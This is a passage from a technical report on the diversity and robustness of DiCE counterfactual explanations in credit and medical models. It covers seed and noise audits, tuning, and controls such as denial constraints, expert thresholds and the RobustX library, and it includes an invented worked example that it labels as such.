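Bove's experiment is also a report of DiCE in use on data with known errors. The model learned from the original German Credit data on 1,000 applicants, and Bove's description doesn't mention the coding mistakes in it. All 23 counterfactuals were for one applicant, and every participant drew on the same set, so the results don't show whether rerunning DiCE or slightly changing the applicant's record would have changed the advice. A domain expert rated how hard each feature would be to change, but those ratings don't show whether a whole counterfactual makes sense.

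Some of the counterfactuals were odd. One required a huge change in the loan amount, and a participant described another that lowered the bank balance to 200 euros. Bove attributes the surprising results to a poor match between DiCE and the random forest. The coding mistakes may also have contributed, but checking this would require training a second model on the corrected data.

Medical researchers have also used DiCE with forests of decision trees. *Gallstone Classification Using Random Forest Optimized by Sand Cat Swarm Optimization Algorithm* and *Breast Cancer Prediction Using Rotation Forest Algorithm* both give DiCE's formula, which includes the reward for diversity. If the researchers ran the standard library on those forests, the search did not use that reward, though readers could easily take the results as evidence of its effect.

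*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* uses DiCE to find which changes in blood markers would shift a prediction from cirrhosis to healthy. It limits each marker to a permitted range and notes that a 2025 review identified clinical validation with such ranges as an open problem. The ranges exclude impossible values, but a counterfactual can still combine values that could not occur together. Moving a marker into the healthy range also might not heal the liver, because the marker may be only a sign of the disease.

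A counterfactual example in *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* changes a patient's prediction from low risk to high, partly by increasing the patient's age. This can show a doctor what affects the model's prediction, but it isn't advice for the patient.

*LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways* reports counterfactuals with perfect validity, a diversity score of 3.945 and an average of two changed features, and treats these figures as signs of strong potential for clinical validity. But these scores are not clinical evidence, because a model that had learned a false link between diet and blood sugar could also produce counterfactuals with perfect validity.

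The study used data from wearable devices and diet records, and such data often contain errors. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes participants who recorded the same activity as "typing" or "studying", misspelled labels, and sensors switched off to save power. Inconsistent labels can distort the model and a missing sensor leaves a gap in the person's record, but a validity score would not reflect either problem.

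## How practitioners set and check the balance

No standard procedure exists for choosing how diverse a set of counterfactuals should be, or for checking how robust the set is to noise. The steps below combine methods from several papers. Some steps have published support, and others are based on reasoning alone.

### Choosing the failure to guard against

A lender should first decide which failure would do the most harm: the set of counterfactuals changes for no good reason, the advice stops working, or the applicant gets no option they can use. If applicants often ask twice or compare notes, a stable set matters most. If the advice takes a year to carry out, the advice still working by then matters most. If many applicants are on fixed salaries, the lender should count how many applicants get at least one valid option they could act on.

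This step requires judgement, but no single score can cover all three failures. A survival rate, for example, leaves out people who got no advice. *Robust to Which Model Change?* reports that APΔS found no counterfactual for 9.6% of breast cancer requests in its tests.

### Measuring the explainer's own variation

Before adding any noise, the lender should run the explainer twice on the unchanged record with the same random seed. If the two sets of counterfactuals differ, some part of the software ignores the seed, which can happen with DiCE's random generator. The lender should then run the explainer with, say, 20 different seeds chosen in advance and measure each set's distance from one reference set. The average distance is the baseline. DiCE's PyTorch generator makes no random choices with its default start, so its baseline should be zero.

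*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) provides a precedent for this step with SHAP, which, unlike DiCE, explains a prediction by giving each feature a share of the credit. The experiments kept the person's record fixed and varied the model's training seeds separately from the explainer's randomness. A team that separates the two can tell whether to work on a steadier model or a steadier explainer.

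Hinns, Goethals and colleagues ran DiCE's random generator on random forests trained on the Adult data, using 50 model seeds and 50 explainer seeds (*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, 2026). Over the same 500 people, the average number of changed features varied more with the explainer's seed than with the model's. Switching to another DiCE generator made a bigger difference than changing the seed, so an audit should use the same generator throughout.

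*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports the opposite for counterfactual explanations of neural networks that make predictions about students in online courses. Changing the model's seed had a large effect on each feature's importance, while changing the explainer's seed had a much smaller effect, and almost none for two courses. The two studies used different models and measures, so neither result can replace a test of the lender's own system.

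Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs match, but the advice still depends on an arbitrary number. Suppose the search produces a pay rise with seed 1 and a longer loan term with seed 2. A lender that always uses seed 1 gives consistent advice, but the applicant never learns about the longer term. A fixed seed also doesn't protect against errors in the record, because the same random choices can lead to a different set of counterfactuals if the record changes.

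Hinns and colleagues also point out that a reproducible result may have been picked from several, with the others discarded. A lender could try 50 seeds, keep the one whose counterfactuals never mention gender, and publish code that reproduces them. Choosing the seeds before seeing any results and recording every run make this harder.

### Adding realistic noise

The lender then adds noise to the record and reruns the explainer with the same list of seeds. As in Leofante and Potyka's test, the lender discards noisy copies that get a different outcome from the model. Counting them is still useful because they show that noise can change the model's decision.

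The noise should match the errors that the lender actually makes, though this recommendation is based on reasoning. The lender can estimate those errors by comparing a sample of old applications with payslips. If clerks mistype one income in 50 and get the rest exactly right, a bell curve that shifts every income slightly is a poor model of the problem. It would be better to test only copies with a typing error, and to report both how far the set moves and how often such errors occur. For a categorical feature such as occupation, the lender can swap categories the way clerks confuse them.

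The lender can also use the noisy runs to quickly check whether the advice is valid. It applies each target from a noisy copy to the correct record and sees whether the model predicts approval.

### An invented audit

In an example with invented numbers, a lender generates five counterfactuals for one refused applicant and keeps them as the reference set. It then runs the explainer on the unchanged record with 20 other seeds, and on 20 noisy copies with the same 20 seeds. A reference counterfactual recurs in a run if the new set contains one within a chosen tolerance of it, here a MAD-weighted distance of 0.1.

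| Counterfactual | Recurs in plain reruns | Recurs with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Longer term | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Smaller loan | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Higher income and smaller loan | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Longer term and smaller loan | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| *Average set distance* | *0.20* | *0.33* |

Three of the five counterfactuals recur in at least 16 of the noisy runs. The fourth is missing about as often without noise as with it, so the explainer's randomness is causing it to drop out. The fifth usually reappears in reruns without noise but rarely in noisy ones, so the lender should check the applicant's data.

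The cut-off of 16 is arbitrary, and 20 runs give only a rough estimate. A counterfactual that recurs in 16 of 20 runs could have a true recurrence rate between about 56% and 94%.

The average set distance is 0.33 with noise, which is 0.13 higher than without it. This suggests that errors of this kind move the applicant's set further than a change of seed does, although the lender would need to check the spread between runs to rule out chance. Reporting only the 0.33 would attribute all of the movement to noise, when the set moves a good deal without it.

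But 0.13 is not the size of the noise's own effect, because distances from two sources don't simply add up. If the noise and the seed push the counterfactuals in unrelated directions, the two effects combine roughly like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. The noise alone would then account for a distance of about

√(0.33² − 0.20²) = 0.26

The lender also can't tell from the difference alone whether diversity caused it. To test that, the lender would have to repeat both sets of runs with the diversity weight at zero and see whether the gap shrinks. The difference also doesn't measure whether the counterfactuals stay valid, since a set can move by 0.33 without any of them becoming invalid. The result is for one applicant, and someone closer to a sharp bend in the decision boundary could get a very different one.

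### Varying the diversity weight and the number of counterfactuals

Researchers have mostly ignored noise in published tuning of DiCE and similar methods. Mothilal and colleagues chose DiCE's default weights based on diversity and proximity. In *DiPACE*, Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025) added terms for plausibility and sparsity to a DiCE-like formula. They tried weights from 0.3 to 1.0 and settled on 0.5 for all four terms, but they used a single random seed and did not test noisy records. Leofante and Potyka did consider set distance, but when tuning their own explainer. The case for plotting diversity, proximity, stability and survival together is therefore based on reasoning.

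The lender should first check that the diversity weight has any effect. Setting it to 0 and then to 10 should give clearly different sets, but it won't with the current PyTorch interface, which drops the setting. The results in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) show how easily this could go unnoticed. The study tested nine combinations of DiCE's proximity and diversity weights to see how well an attacker could work out whose records were in the training data. With the proximity weight at 0.5, raising the diversity weight from 0.1 to 0.5 left the four reported scores for one attack identical to three decimal places. Diversity may make no difference to this attack, or the weight may never have reached the generator, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

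A reasonable first grid has diversity weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 and sets of two, three and five counterfactuals. With 50 records and 40 runs per record, these 12 settings need 24,000 runs. At 73 seconds each, the fastest average for DiCE in Leofante and Potyka's main tests, this would take about 20 days on one computer. Starting with ten records and dropping the worst settings early makes the search manageable.

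For each set size, the lender can plot four panels against the diversity weight:

- **Diversity:** the mean and minimum distance between counterfactuals. The DPP score is unsuitable for comparing set sizes, because it falls as a set grows.
- **Proximity:** the average distance from the person's record.
- **Stability:** the average set distance, with and without noise.
- **Survival:** the share of individual counterfactuals that stay valid, the share of sets in which all do, and the share in which at least one does.

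For the survival panel, the lender keeps the counterfactuals fixed and tests them on models it might use next. *Robust to Which Model Change?* recommends also reporting how many predictions each kind of model change alters. Without that figure, high survival might only mean the new models were almost the same as the old one.

If diversity levels off while the set distance under noise keeps rising, a higher weight adds instability with little gain in diversity. Otherwise, the lender has to trade diversity against stability, and it helps to write down the rule for doing so before looking at the plot. For example, the lender might choose the most diverse setting in which at least 90% of counterfactuals survive and noise adds no more than 0.1 to the set distance.

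The lender should then confirm the choice on new records and new models. *Robust to Which Model Change?* likewise used separate models for tuning and testing.

### Controls and their costs

If no setting is good enough, the lender can change how it produces or selects the counterfactuals.

| Control | What it can improve | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting candidates that recur | Stability | Many more runs, less variety | Reasoning |
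| A larger margin | Survival | Larger changes for the person | Experiments |
| Locking or limiting features | Usable options | Fewer distinct options | One small experiment |
| Denial constraints | Realistic options | Running time, reliance on clean data | Experiments without noise |
| Expert thresholds | Changes that people notice | Larger changes than the model requires | One experiment without noise |
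| Cleaning the data | Stability and survival | Old advice may fail | Reasoning, limited evidence |

The lender can pool the counterfactuals from many seeds and noisy copies, group those within the tolerance, and pick a varied set from the groups that recur most often. In the invented audit, this would leave three options instead of five.

Leofante and Potyka's explainer also picks a varied set from many nearby candidates, but it doesn't use recurrence under noise to select them. They note that a fixed number of candidates can't adapt to how densely the training records lie around the person. A counterfactual may recur only because the search finds it easily, which doesn't make it better advice. Any selection step also lets the lender drop options that reveal something embarrassing, so the step should follow a fixed rule.

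A larger margin protects advice against changes to the model and against people not following it exactly, but it doesn't stop the explainer from switching between recommending a pay rise and recommending a longer loan term. Past a certain point, enlarging the margin may also be wasted effort, as with the stricter setting of RobX.

Sanderson and colleagues measured the effect of locking features such as sex and ethnicity and allowing age only to increase. On heart disease data, diversity fell from 0.95 to 0.75. On credit approval data, where they also locked past defaults and capped income, it fell from 0.93 to 0.16. The model's average confidence in the counterfactuals fell too, from 0.73 to 0.62 on the credit data, which leaves less margin before the prediction flips. The constrained counterfactuals were, however, closer to the original record.

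The drop from 0.93 to 0.16 overstates what the applicant lost. Sanderson and colleagues print an example set for the unconstrained version, and all five counterfactuals in it change both the applicant's ethnicity and their record of past defaults. The applicant couldn't have used any of them, even though the set was diverse.

**Denial constraints** rule out impossible combinations without locking whole features. Asael and colleagues enforce them in four steps:

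1. DiCE generates counterfactuals as usual.
2. A constraint solver moves each one to the nearest record that obeys every rule.
3. The model checks the result. If the move has lost the desired outcome, DiCE starts a new search from that point.
4. Once there are enough valid results, the method picks the final set one at a time, balancing diversity against distance.

In one worked example, DiCE proposes enlarging a one-bedroom Manhattan condo from 679 to 1,750 square feet to bring its predicted price above $1 million. That breaks the floor-space rule because the data include a Brooklyn condo with more bedrooms and bathrooms but only 704 square feet. The solver therefore cuts the proposal to 704 square feet, but the model then predicts a price below $1 million again, and DiCE has to try a different change.

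The counterfactuals satisfied every rule on all four datasets. Their combined distance from the original record rose by less than 10% on Adult and the tax data and by about 31% on the larger census dataset, but fell by 36% to 45% on New York housing. The method took between 1.1 and 10.5 times as long as DiCE alone.

The condo example also shows that, with this control, one wrong training record can change the advice even if the model stays the same. If someone had typed 704 instead of 1,704 for the Brooklyn condo, correcting the mistake would raise the limit to 1,400 square feet, based on the four sample records in the paper. Asael and colleagues didn't test their method on data with errors.

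**Expert thresholds.** *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* introduces DiCE_f, a version of DiCE in which the user or an expert supplies words for ranges of values, such as "low", "medium" and "high". Each feature becomes a number between 0 and 1 that stays the same across the core of a word's range and changes gradually between ranges. DiCE_f uses these numbers to measure distances and search for counterfactuals, so every change it makes to a feature also changes how the user would describe that feature.

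The study tested the method on predictions of US flight delays, with five counterfactuals per flight. All of DiCE_f's counterfactuals were fully perceptible, meaning that every changed feature also got a new description, compared with only 30.8% of plain DiCE's. Both versions changed a median of five features when the model used the original values. DiCE_f's sets were also more diverse (7.58 against 2.83), but the study measured diversity on the new scale, which favours DiCE_f. The model was built from decision trees, so these results may not apply to DiCE's gradient search.

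The study included no noisy records, but its design may improve stability. If both the model and the search use the new numbers, an error within the core of a word's range does not change their inputs. The model was almost as accurate with these numbers (87.5%) as without them (87.8%).

Requiring a perceptible change may make the proposed change larger than necessary. If an applicant calls any income from £45,000 to £60,000 "medium", a raise from £50,000 to the toy lender's target of £55,000 would not count as a change. The explainer would have to propose more than £60,000, although a £5,000 raise is enough.

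**Cleaning the data** reduces the noise itself, and the audit can show where to start. If noise in income changes the set of counterfactuals and noise in the loan term doesn't, the lender should verify incomes first. Correcting the training data means retraining the model, so the lender should do it before issuing advice where possible, and otherwise recheck old advice against the new model. The benefit can be small, as when corrections to the German Credit dataset barely affected DiCE's counterfactuals.

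Data-cleaning software can't replace a method that repairs the counterfactuals themselves. When Asael and colleagues ran the cleaning program HoloClean on DiCE's output, it left 89% of the rule violations unfixed on the Adult dataset and all of them on the New York housing dataset.

### What RobustX covers

A lender can use existing code for some of these tests. *RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library with nine methods for generating robust counterfactuals, four ordinary methods for comparison, and five robustness tests. The library works with scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch models.

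RobustX covers sets of counterfactuals through Leofante and Potyka's diverse explainer and a test that uses their set distance to measure stability when the input changes. The other four tests check whether a counterfactual remains valid after retraining (one test), after small changes to the model's parameters (two), or under other models trained for the same task (one). The paper lists no test for counterfactuals that a person follows inexactly.

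DiCE is not among the 13 methods, but the library can evaluate counterfactuals from other software, so a lender could export a DiCE set and test its survival. Stability is harder to test this way because the test requires a new set for each noisy record. The lender would have to add DiCE to the library as a generator, which the library's design allows, or calculate the set distance separately.

Jiang, Marzari and colleagues demonstrate the library with a small neural network and 102 records from a dataset called ionosphere. The robustness column shows the share of counterfactuals that pass a test for small changes to the network's parameters:

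| Method | Distance | Robust | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCE (closest counterfactual) | 2.95 | 0% | 3.4 |
| Nearest training record | 5.76 | 51.6% | 0.2 |
| MCER | 4.84 | 64.8% | 137.6 |
| PROPLACE | 6.02 | 100% | 12.9 |
| RNCE | 6.03 | 100% | 3.9 |
| STCE | 7.30 | 100% | 39.7 |

None of the closest counterfactuals passed, and full robustness required going about twice as far. But RNCE's counterfactuals were only 5% further away than the nearest training records, of which barely half passed. All six methods in this example return a single counterfactual, so it shows how much distance a margin adds but not the effect of requiring diversity.

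### Exploring a model and advising a person

The right balance also depends on who will use the counterfactuals. Developers debugging a model can tolerate, and may even want, a set that changes with the random seed, since each new set can reveal another part of the model's behaviour. They can use a high diversity weight, ask for many counterfactuals and let every feature vary. In one of Mothilal and colleagues' examples, the model predicted that an African-American woman would reoffend, and one of her counterfactuals reversed the prediction by changing only her race, to Caucasian. She can't act on that, but it helps a developer check the model for bias.

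Someone who will spend a year acting on a lender's advice needs a short list of options that they can carry out, with enough margin to still work after a likely change in the model. Mothilal and colleagues expect people to look at a first set of counterfactuals, add their own constraints and ask for a more focused set. The lender should keep the seed, settings and model version with the advice so that it can explain any later change.

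Locking features can make counterfactuals more useful as advice to applicants, but it can also hide bias from auditors. When Sanderson and colleagues left ethnicity free to vary, the counterfactuals changed it, which suggested that the credit model might be biased. Locking ethnicity made the advice more realistic but removed this evidence of possible bias. A lender can avoid this conflict by running the explainer twice, with locked features for the applicant and without them for the auditor.

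An auditor needs to look at more than a few cases. Hinns and colleagues describe a lender that claims to show the counterfactual with the fewest changes, but secretly avoids any that alter sex, relationship or marital status. In a test on the Adult data with ten DiCE runs per person, the explanations for the first ten people all fit the lender's claim, but eight of the first 100 people had received a counterfactual with more changes than necessary.
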